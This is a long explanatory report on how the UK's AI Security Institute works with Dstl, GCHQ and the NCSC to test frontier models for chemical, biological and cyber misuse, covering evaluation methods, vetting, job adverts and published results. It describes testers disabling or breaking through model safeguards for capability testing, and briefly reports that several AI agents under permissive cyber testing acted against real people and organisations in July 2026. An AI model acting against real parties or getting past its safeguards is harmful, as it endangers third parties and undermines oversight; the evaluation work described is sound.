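# How Dstl, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre take part in UK security testing of frontier AI models

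## The four organisations and what a security test of an AI model involves

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, tests frontier AI models for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious attack, especially a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AISI says it draws on three older and more secretive organisations: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. Officials publish little about what these three contribute.

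### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and came away with the impression that the pace of progress had surprised even them. That year the government set up a small expert team, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a UK AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce became that institute. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The change came with a partnership with Dstl. The AI Now Institute, a campaigning research group, took this as a sign that ministers were turning towards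 military and national security uses of AI, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, gives it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. Under the same document, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release.

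Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government then broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*, 22 July 2026). At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still placed the institute in the old department. Louise Haigh became Minister for the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, reports to Parliament on AISI's work. He has a seat at the cabinet table, as he noted in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The July changes also created an "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government to drive overall AI strategy. This body is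 separate from the taskforce of 2023.

Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser on AI who helped to establish the institute, became its director in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment and that of Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer; Adam Beaumont, the previous interim director, returned to GCHQ. Burnikell's official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* page, also gives his title as Chief Strategy Officer, but AISI called both men its "Directors" when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Jade Leung, the institute's Chief Technology Officer for years, left that post at the end of September and became Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security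 Institute* (2026).

### Dstl, GCHQ and the NCSC

Dstl is the Ministry of Defence's science and technology organisation and answers to the Defence Secretary. Its work covers most of the armed forces' scientific needs, but its chemical and biological defence work, at Porton Down in Wiltshire, is the part that matters for AI testing. Scientists there study dangerous agents to detect them, protect people against them and treat anyone they harm. Few other employers in Britain have staff who know from practice what is hard about making or using a chemical or biological weapon.

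GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, is the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency. It intercepts and analyses communications, and works on both cyber attack and cyber defence. The law lets it intercept only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people overseas, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, a Director appointed by the Secretary of State, currently Anne Keast-Butler, controls its operations. The Foreign Secretary, who since July 2026 has been Ed Miliband, has day-to-day ministerial responsibility for the agency. Its operations also need a minister's authorisation, normally from the Foreign Secretary or the Home Secretary, according to the UK government's 2013 *Foreign Secretary statement to the House of Commons* on GCHQ.

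The NCSC is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. It advises companies, public bodies and individuals on protecting their systems, and helps them when an attack succeeds. *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) calls GCHQ the NCSC's "parent agency". In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the NCSC had published practical advice the previous month on deploying AI agents securely, and that it was leading Cyber Shield, a long-term national cyber defence programme that uses AI.

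An official reference to help from the NCSC means that GCHQ helped, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, but it does not necessarily mean that GCHQ's intelligence gatherers were involved. An adviser who reviews the security of a test network and an analyst who knows what tools a hostile state uses may both work for GCHQ, but they would contribute very different knowledge to a test.

The four organisations answer to three departments, and no single minister below the prime minister is responsible for all of them. They do come together in joint bodies, including the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership that the government launched in November 2024.

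### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from doing something. The fullest public description of the British approach is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote around the end of its first year. Some of the practices it describes will have changed since, but evaluators still use the same basic types of test.

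The simplest test is a set of questions. Specialists write the questions, for example about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and a marking scheme that lists what a good answer must contain. The testers put the questions to the model, and a second AI model marks the answers against the scheme. Human experts also mark some of the answers so that the testers can check and adjust the automatic marks. These tests are cheap and quick, and can cover many topics. They are also unlike real use, since a person with a harmful project would not give the model an exam. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

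For longer tasks, the testers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again, often over many steps. Cyber testers often use a format called "capture the flag", in which they hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a target computer system and the agent has to break in and find it. A computer can score the result because the agent either finds the flag or does not, and the testers can make the task as easy or as elaborate as they like. The institute considered it an open question whether testers learn more from many narrow tasks or from a few large, realistic ones.

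In expert red teaming, a specialist spends hours or days testing the model. The specialist may work through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, to see how much the model helps with each, or may start from a broad goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and explore freely. Red teaming comes closer to how a determined person would use the model. It also takes a lot of specialists' time, so testers cover fewer subjects and usually run each scenario only once, which means chance can affect the results.

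An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices complete a planning task with a search engine, and 35 out of 100 comparable novices complete it with the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Of all the forms of testing, this one comes closest to answering the question security officials have, but it is also the slowest and most delicate. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to find a harmless task that requires the same skills and show that it is a fair substitute.

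Developers usually leave little time between finishing a model and releasing it, so the AI Security Institute planned its tests in three tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in some worrying ability, testers spend another week or two on manual work and some red teaming. Full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, takes several weeks, and the institute keeps it for the most serious findings. The institute recognised that the first tier is the weak point, because if a quick test misses a worrying ability, nobody may run the slower test that would have detected it.

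A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Models do better with well-chosen instructions, extra training on the subject, or better tools, and a well-funded attacker would supply all three. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They must not practise on the questions they later use in the test, or they will overstate what the model can do. Even so, the institute conceded that it was far from showing that its results came close to what a motivated attacker could achieve.

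### Safeguards, and why testers sometimes have them off

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful requests and answers. These measures, called safeguards, make it harder to find out what a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester still does not know whether it could have given a useful explanation.

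Testers measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards because safeguards can fail. Users find wordings that get past them, thieves might steal the model and run it without its filters, and if a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove its refusals. Testers therefore often measure ability with some safeguards off or reduced, either by using a version the developer provides or by breaking through the safeguards themselves. They test the safeguards by leaving them on and attacking them. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes the institute's cyber tests as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. Those conditions measure ability more accurately but make the test more hazardous. The institute wrote the report because several of the agents under test acted against real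 people and organisations in July 2026.

### Why secret knowledge comes into it

A test score alone is little evidence of how dangerous a model is. If a model beats trained scientists on questions about troubleshooting a biological procedure, the result is alarming when troubleshooting is where would-be attackers usually get stuck. It matters much less when they usually fail earlier, because they cannot obtain the material, or later, because they cannot spread it. Similarly, a model may take over a practice network, but what that implies for a water company depends on how the company monitors its systems and whether the likely attackers already have equally good tools.

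Evaluators build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a given kind of actor could use a model's ability to cause real harm. They use it to decide which abilities to test, whom to compare the model with, and what score should cause concern. The AI Security Institute wrote that detailed risk modelling often needs "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors". Dstl holds information on paths to harm with chemical and biological weapons, and GCHQ holds information on both the paths to harm and the threat actors in cyber attacks.

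The UK government went further in the 2023 founding document, arguing that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because these need very sensitive knowledge. As worded, that claim goes too far. AI companies run their own biological and cyber tests, and they can hire outside experts and read the open scientific literature. But they cannot easily get a current picture of what particular hostile groups are trying to do and where those groups are failing. The argument for involving the agencies rests on this narrower gap in what companies know, and it does not require agency staff to work directly with an AI model. A Dstl scientist could help write the questions, correct a risk model or read the results, and AISI's staff could still run every test.

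How such knowledge can be shared depends on its classification. The UK government classifies its information at one of three levels. OFFICIAL covers the great majority of government business, including much that is sensitive. SECRET is for material whose disclosure could seriously damage defence, foreign relations or the fight against serious crime, and TOP SECRET is for material whose disclosure could cause many deaths or threaten the country's security. The government vets people before it lets them work regularly with SECRET or TOP SECRET material. The usual clearance for SECRET is a Security Check, which covers criminal, financial and security records. For TOP SECRET it is Developed Vetting, which adds a long interview and a much closer look at the person's life. Cleared officials still see only the material their jobs require.

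Under these rules, a developer whose engineers hold no UK clearance could not read a SECRET assessment of its own model, so someone would have to write a version they were allowed to see. Unclassified information can also be confidential, because a contract can require a tester to keep a company's unreleased model and its results private. A refusal to publish therefore does not prove that an intelligence agency took part.

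The public evidence on the agencies' role is spread across several kinds of document, each of them incomplete. Ministers' statements and job announcements can show that two bodies work together, but often leave out who did what. Published test results give scores but seldom the questions, because a detailed set of questions about weapons would itself help an attacker. Accounts of trials on government networks are more about defence than about testing new models. Access agreements set out what the parties intend to do, and a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safeguards, contains what the developer chose to include. An incident investigation is very detailed but covers a single failure. Reporting rules show where findings should go, but findings have not always gone there. If an agency's name appears in none of these documents, it may have had no part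 in the work, or it may have had a part that officials are not free to describe.

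## What official statements and appointments show about the agencies' part

The head of GCHQ advised the team that became AISI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's forerunner, announced an advisory board in its first progress report in September. Three of the members came from the security side of government: Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. They joined prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The taskforce said only that some risks from frontier AI touch on national security, and did not set out the board's duties.

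The new institute kept the board. Keast-Butler and Collins were still members in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute's later *About* page describes the board as "national security and machine learning leaders" and names only Bengio. Keast-Butler's seat let her, as GCHQ's director, hear about the institute's plans and comment on them. It is poor evidence about the tests themselves, because the head of an intelligence agency is unlikely to review individual test questions.

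### What ministers and AISI have promised

In the founding document of November 2023, the UK government gave two reasons for a state testing body besides its claim about secret knowledge: companies test their own models to no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results. It devoted one sentence to involving the agencies, saying that the institute would draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community" when it assessed national security risks, and it named no agency. Elsewhere it said that tests for dangerous uses of AI, including cyber crime and weapons, would "draw heavily from relevant expertise inside and outside of government". The government thus made a commitment to consult people without specifying whom or about what.

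More concretely, the government's document listed secure ways to prompt or fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen material) with sensitive data as an example of research the institute might take on. Testers could then measure how much more dangerous a model becomes once it has learned from secret information, without showing that information to the developer.

The agencies and the institute next appeared together in November 2024, as partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced it at a NATO conference in London. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) listed GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and the institute among the partners, along with two government departments, two universities, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the innovation company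 Plexal. Sims reported that the government put in an initial £8.22 million and wanted LASR to work first with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

LASR's purpose is to assess what AI means for national security, which is much wider than testing new models. Its membership is a little unclear. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists GCHQ and the NCSC but not Dstl or AISI, while LASR's own launch notice just says "UK Government" (LASR, 2024). Shared membership gave officials from these bodies a reason to meet, but it does not prove that they tested anything together.

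When AISI was renamed in February 2025, ministers named Dstl as a partner in the institute's own work, in three slightly different ways. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, gave the most specific version in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute would collaborate with Dstl "to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI". Dual-use science can serve both good and harmful ends, and for AISI the term mostly means chemistry and biology. Kyle also said that AISI's scientists were already building on the NCSC's expertise to understand how AI could help cyber attackers.

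In a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said more vaguely that AISI would work with Dstl and others to assess "the risks posed by frontier AI". Ten days later, Kyle's (2025) written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, listed Dstl, LASR, the NCSC and the national security community as partners but gave Dstl no particular task. To assess a model's capabilities, someone has to test it or at least study test results closely, whereas an official can assess a risk by reading reports. So the Munich speech implied that Dstl would help measure what models can do, but Kyle's statement did not. The speech, press release and written statement gave no budget, staff numbers or date by which AISI and Dstl would produce something, and they mentioned GCHQ only through the NCSC and LASR.

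In *Our Research Agenda*, published after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, AISI named LASR, the NCSC, Dstl and "the national security community" as partners, and credited its partnerships with giving it "deep insight into existing threats". This is the clearest official statement that the agencies supply information about threats. AISI also credited the NCSC with helping to identify cyber risk scenarios, but the agenda gives no details of AISI's work on dual-use science, where Dstl would be involved.

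AISI was more open about its work on crime. It said it had developed a set of questions asking for help with offences such as embezzlement "in collaboration with UK government partners", and had then put reworded versions to a range of models. So other parts of government do sometimes help to write AISI's tests, and AISI is willing to acknowledge this when the subject is fraud. It did not name the partners, but the Home Office is the obvious candidate because it runs the criminal misuse work jointly with AISI.

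In December 2025, AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of testing. The UK government's accompanying *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) mentions the agencies in one line, which lists the NCSC and unnamed "defence science agencies" among the bodies that help AISI to keep track of new developments, deal with cyber threats and make the country more resilient. The government put this line under the heading of national security coordination and described testing under a separate heading, as something AISI does independently. This suggests that the agencies help the government to respond to what AISI finds. The wording does not rule out that they also help with the tests, but the government could have stated here that Dstl had helped to test the models, and it did not.

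The most recent statements concern the NCSC. In October 2026, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credited the NCSC with helping to make AISI's test environment more secure. Less than two weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Both jobs are practical and have a definite aim, unlike most of what officials had announced before, and both concern safety precautions and emergencies rather than measuring a model's abilities.

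### Staff, vetting and job adverts

The most senior known link between the agencies and AISI was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, who became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. AISI confirmed the appointment after a news site asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had come from the prime minister's office. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. At GCHQ he oversaw efforts to understand AI threats and to speed up the responsible use of AI, and during his career he also ran an AI research laboratory and led crisis work during major terrorist incidents (the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*).

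Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called the appointment a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer expected it to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. Both readings are plausible, but they are guesses based on the director's career. A director chooses priorities and hires people, and one from GCHQ would know whom to contact there about a given threat. But he ran a research institute whose senior scientists had come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the announcements did not give GCHQ itself any say over the tests. UKTN reported that he returned to a previous position at GCHQ when he left AISI, which suggests that the agency had lent him.

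There is little evidence about the backgrounds of individual staff below the director. In May 2026 a New York Times article, republished by The Star, described the AI Security Institute as "a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", with staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but it gave no numbers. A code breaker on the staff probably once worked for GCHQ, but a weapons inspector could have come from Dstl, another part of the Ministry of Defence or an international body. The institute's own description is different. It says its technical staff have experience in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and mentions the national security community when it describes its policy, operations and strategy teams. If that is accurate, many of the people with an intelligence background may be planning the work and briefing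 ministers rather than running the tests.

Job adverts give more detail. They are good evidence of what an employer expected to need, but they don't prove that the work took place. The most informative is the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026), with a closing date of 19 July 2026. The manager would join the team that tests models for chemical and biological risk, and would handle its technical dealings with "Dstl, UKHSA, MOD, and others" (UKHSA is the UK Health Security Agency, and MOD the Ministry of Defence). AISI said these dealings involve arranging data sharing, doing joint technical work, and working out what access the team needs to classified computers. AISI also expected the team to engage more deeply with the security services over the following year.

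This goes well beyond the ministers' statements, because it suggests that by the summer of 2026 AISI had, or was about to have, enough technical dealings with Dstl to pay someone to manage them. It is still unclear what these dealings involve. Joint technical work might mean writing biology questions together or studying specialised protein-design software, which the same team examines. "Data-sharing arrangements" could cover threat information coming in from Dstl, test results going out, or both.

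The chemical and biological team's vetting requirements suggest that its staff deal with very sensitive material. When AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for someone to lead its research on specialised biology and chemistry models, and the job required Developed Vetting and British nationality. So the team already expected to handle TOP SECRET material before ministers announced the partnership with Dstl. AISI has not been consistent, however. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, a later advert for what looks like a similar job, required only a Security Check and was open to several other nationalities. Its *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* required Developed Vetting for positions in the team. Some jobs elsewhere in the institute need no national security vetting, according to its careers page.

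High clearance lets a person see the agencies' secrets, but it does not show that the agencies shared any. The team may also need clearance because of its own work, since a list of the points at which a frontier model can help someone make a nerve agent should be kept secret, whoever wrote it.

The adverts also show how much AISI can do without help. The AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* listed virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts and long-standing chemical and biological policy specialists among its staff. New recruits' duties include designing tests and working out realistic routes to harm, two jobs one might have expected Porton Down to do. When AISI advertised for the workstream lead, the team had about 20 people, including some "government experts", and civil servants could apply to join on loan. A Dstl scientist could have joined that way, but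 no public document names one who did.

A related plan suggests that the agencies' knowledge and AISI's skills were still largely separate in 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, advertised for someone to set up a non-profit laboratory that would use AI, government data and "classified threat insight" to build defences against disease, such as faster design of medical treatments. The appointee would report to AISI's director and Chief Technology Officer, and would work with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence and others to obtain classified computing and data. DSIT's *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab* justifies the laboratory on the grounds that it would unite capabilities that "do not currently sit in one place", including the government's knowledge of threats and leading AI and biology talent. The laboratory would build defensive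 tools, so the plan does not settle how AISI tests models, but it does make it harder to believe that a full exchange of secret knowledge was already routine.

The adverts for the cyber team are less specific. The AI Security Institute (AISI) named the NCSC as one of the bodies the team collaborates with, alongside the UK and US governments and AI companies, and used almost the same words in its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. In the advert for the head of the team, AISI said it expected the postholder to represent it in discussions with "intelligence and security partners". GCHQ is surely one of those partners, though AISI did not name it.

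### Four kinds of contribution

An agency could contribute to AISI's testing in at least four ways: passing on information about threats, lending people, writing or reviewing the tests, or helping to interpret the results. These need very different amounts of cooperation. A single briefing may be enough to warn AISI about a threat, while writing a test together takes weeks. The table sets out the evidence for each in official statements, appointments and job adverts.

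| Contribution | Dstl | NCSC | Rest of GCHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat information | Documented, in general terms | Documented, including help with cyber risk scenarios | Inferred from mentions of the "national security community" and "intelligence and security partners" |
| People | Inferred from "government experts" and "weapons inspectors" on the staff | No public trace | Documented: Keast-Butler on the advisory board, Beaumont as interim director |
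| Writing or reviewing tests | Inferred from Kyle's Munich speech and from "joint technical work" | Inferred from the help with risk scenarios | No public trace |
| Interpreting results | Inferred from Kyle's Munich speech | Inferred from its work with AISI on monitoring threats | No public trace |

Threat information is the best documented of the four, although the only evidence for Dstl is one sentence in the research agenda. Providing it fits what is known about the agencies' ordinary work. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the government's October 2023 analysis of AI risks included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The agencies were already writing about AI threats before AISI opened, and they are unlikely to have refused to show such work to cleared officials at an institute that GCHQ's director advised.

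The inference that Dstl helps to write or review tests is fairly strong. Kyle promised in 2025 that Dstl would help to assess models' scientific abilities, and in 2026 AISI was hiring someone to manage joint technical work with Dstl. The simplest explanation is that the joint work followed from the promise. The inference is weaker for the NCSC, since a person can help to decide which attacks matter without seeing the resulting test.

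Official sources contain the least information about how test results are interpreted, which may be where the agencies' knowledge is most useful. Someone has to judge whether the capability a model shows in a test would make any difference to a real group with real equipment. The UK government has confirmed that AISI's findings reach "national security partners", who will presumably form their own view of them. It has not explained whether they share that view with AISI, or whether it changes what AISI tells a developer.

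The NCSC's help with the security of AISI's test systems falls outside all four. It is better documented than almost anything in the table, perhaps because disclosing this help reveals nothing about an enemy.

### Expertise from outside government

AISI has never depended on the agencies alone. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced its advisory board and its first technical partners in the same report, and all the partners were private firms or non-profits. Trail of Bits, a security research and consulting firm, would do the cyber work. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical software who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, would lead that work. ARC Evals, a non-profit, would help assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the Bletchley summit. The taskforce also planned to work with researchers at RAND, an American research organisation.

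Although GCHQ is the state's expert in cyber security, the taskforce turned to the consultancy Trail of Bits for hands-on research in that field and gave GCHQ's director a seat on a board. This made sense because Trail of Bits could start quickly and publish its work. The skills needed to build a cyber test, such as finding software flaws and judging how hard they are to exploit, are common in the private sector, and only knowledge of particular attackers is hard to buy.

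The choice also weakens the government's claim, made two months later, that only governments can run national security tests. In the same founding document, the government planned to work with private evaluation organisations and hoped that companies would lend it staff. Its practice suggests a narrower belief, that a government has to run the programme and hold the secrets but outsiders can do much of the technical work. This also means that a sophisticated test from AISI isn't evidence that an agency helped, because AISI's own scientists or a contractor could have written it.

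### The objection to the Dstl partnership

Khlaaf, who by February 2025 had become chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wrote its response to the renaming. Khlaaf (2025) saw a turn towards military AI in the Dstl partnership, and pointed out that it came just as the big AI companies were offering their models for national security work. She thought this dangerous in itself because frontier models have security weaknesses, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data that a defence ministry has used to train one. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these problems, but feared that a light inspection "under the banner of security" would give the models unjustified approval. She wanted evaluators who were independent of the AI industry, and warned that rushing the models into military use would make the country less secure.

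Making the government's case, Kyle told the Munich conference that hackers working for hostile states were already using AI, that in 2024 models had for the first time matched people with PhDs on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers could get around the safeguards of every model AISI had examined. He argued that businesses would not adopt a technology they could not trust, so security would help growth. He also presented the change as a clarification, and the UK government's press release quoted him as saying that AISI's work "won't change".

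Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on bias or discrimination, and that its new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That last claim is not quite right. The UK government had made the effects of AI on society one of four areas for early testing in the founding document, and had included biased outputs and discrimination in it, so ministers had narrowed the institute's remit, at least on paper.

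The narrower remit still does not amount to military use. Ministers asked Dstl to help assess what frontier models could do in the wrong hands, which is different from deciding whether the British army should use them. AISI does not certify models as safe for any purpose, so it has no formal way to give a model the approval Khlaaf feared. The partnership may even help with independence from industry, because Dstl's scientists have nothing to sell and can challenge a developer's account of its own model.

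Khlaaf's concern about where the ties could lead has more merit. The agencies that advise AISI on threats also want to use AI, and Beaumont's job at GCHQ had covered both. LASR, an AISI partner, has an Offensive Security Unit at the Alan Turing Institute that works closely with government to design and assess new ways to attack with AI. The Institute says the unit's purpose is defensive, because nobody can prepare for attacks they do not understand, but its methods could be used for attack as well as defence. Khlaaf's warning would seem right if AISI was lenient with a model that the Ministry of Defence wanted to buy, but nothing in the official statements or job adverts indicates that this has happened.

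## Chemical and biological tests: what is published and where Dstl's knowledge would enter

AISI has published enough about its chemical and biological tests for an outsider to follow how they work, but not to repeat them. Its accounts of the tests from 2024 and 2025 do not name Dstl as a contributor to any result. A simple web search finds nothing by Dstl about language models and chemical or biological weapons, although its annual reports or job adverts may mention the subject. What Dstl could add depends on what the tests measure and what someone would still have to find out before calling a model dangerous.

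### The question sets

The earliest figures are in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). AISI found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It did not publish the questions. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, for example by training a model on the test.

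Higher scores did not yet make the models very useful to novices. In other early work on misuse, AISI found that web search and language models mostly gave people about the same information. The models were sometimes faster and, in a few cases, could coach a user through a problem, which search could not do. But they were wrong so often that AISI thought they might leave a novice worse off.

In May 2024 AISI reported a larger test, in which five publicly available models answered more than 600 questions that experts had written privately. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and ways of automating or outsourcing biological work. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them, misconceptions included, and others as an expert might who wanted to work faster. Most of the models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and take up to an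 hour over each question. The models were weaker on some topics. For instance, they sometimes used commands that did not exist when writing code for laboratory robots.

To write such questions, AISI starts from a risk model. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advised writers to consider what a correct answer would imply about the risk and who would plausibly ask the question. They found that writers often wrote exam questions, which real users would never type. AISI usually puts a draft through two or three rounds of trial answers and corrections. The model under test then answers each question, typically five times. For each new system, human experts usually check the automatic marks on 50 answers from each question set.

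The best public results come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers models released up to that October. By then AISI had separate question sets for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. It compared the models with experts who had a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent experience, such as four years or more in biosecurity policy. AISI did not say that any of these experts had worked on weapons or on defence against them.

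| Test | Expert score | Best models | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher, or about 61% | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | No figure given, but "quickly catching up" | Not stated |
| Biology troubleshooting questions | 44% | Almost 90% higher, or about 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

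These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so a model that beats the experts by 60% has not scored 60 points more than they did. On the biology questions, the best model still missed roughly four marks in ten. The troubleshooting score is much closer to the maximum, and once every new model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer be used to tell which of them is more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, having mostly scored below experts in early 2023. It is harder to get full marks on AISI's open-ended questions, but models have improved a great deal since October 2025.

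### Protocols and people

A model that knows many facts may still give poor instructions for an experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how AISI tests this by asking a model for a protocol, meaning complete step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. In its harmless worked example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants.

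Experts write a marking scheme from 0 to 10, in which each level adds requirements to the one below. An answer that reaches 5 has every essential component, and AISI calls it feasible. A second model grades each answer by going up the levels and stopping at the first one the answer fails. It does this ten times per answer, and AISI takes the median score.

On the petunia task, 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, counted as feasible. Human experts re-marked a small sample of the feasible answers and downgraded more than 70% of them. Often the answer had left out the name of a particular genetic tool, which the marking scheme required, and the automatic marker had missed the omission. Pencharz and his colleagues were unsure whether that detail mattered much to success in the laboratory. They also wrote that a small group of experts had set the pass mark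 and that they would prefer a larger group. Any university with a plant science department could supply more petunia experts, but far fewer people are expert in dangerous pathogens or nerve agents, and some of them work at Porton Down.

The Trends Report says that by late 2024 models were producing feasible protocols for experiments in what AISI calls dual-use biology. AISI had some of these protocols checked in a laboratory, and they proved workable.

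AISI also ran an uplift study in which non-experts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The chance of success rose by a smaller factor. If one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, a little over half would have succeeded with the model. AISI did not publish the success rates or the number of participants, so readers cannot tell how many more people succeeded with the model.

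AISI has published even less about practical work. It said that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate and no comparison with a group who had only the internet. The heavier users may have been keener or more careful people who would have done better anyway.

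### Results from 2026

AISI's list of posts for 2026, up to late October, has only two under chemistry and biology, both dated 26 October. One is about whether developers can make protein models that anyone can download safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked, but that further training might undo it. Neither post measures how much a general-purpose model helps a person.

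The other post is about whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological software from a published description. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which appears to be the full study, gave agents limited descriptions of three such tools, along with training resources and a fixed amount of time and computing power. The agents nearly matched one protein-design tool, and they matched or beat the published results of a tool that generates molecules. No attempt clearly succeeded with the third tool. Withholding a tool's code may therefore not stop others from reproducing what it can do. Making anything physical would take much more than the software, however. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* quotes a US National Academies report which found that such tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a real organism.

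AISI's cyber team, by contrast, published results for several named models in 2026. For biology, the public has to rely on developers and non-profits. The non-profit SecureBio has published an assessment of OpenAI models that came after GPT-5.4, using question sets that extend to practical troubleshooting with agents that could be weaponised. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical concern, partly because it had not tested how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user. SecureBio published this conclusion without releasing its questions, and AISI could probably do the same.

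### From a test score to a weapon

If a new model scored 65% on AISI's biology questions, against the experts' 38%, it would evidently know a lot of biology and be able to explain it. The score alone would not be enough to show that the model would help a person make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides making a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A person could fail at any of these stages, and a good score on general questions is mostly evidence about ideation.

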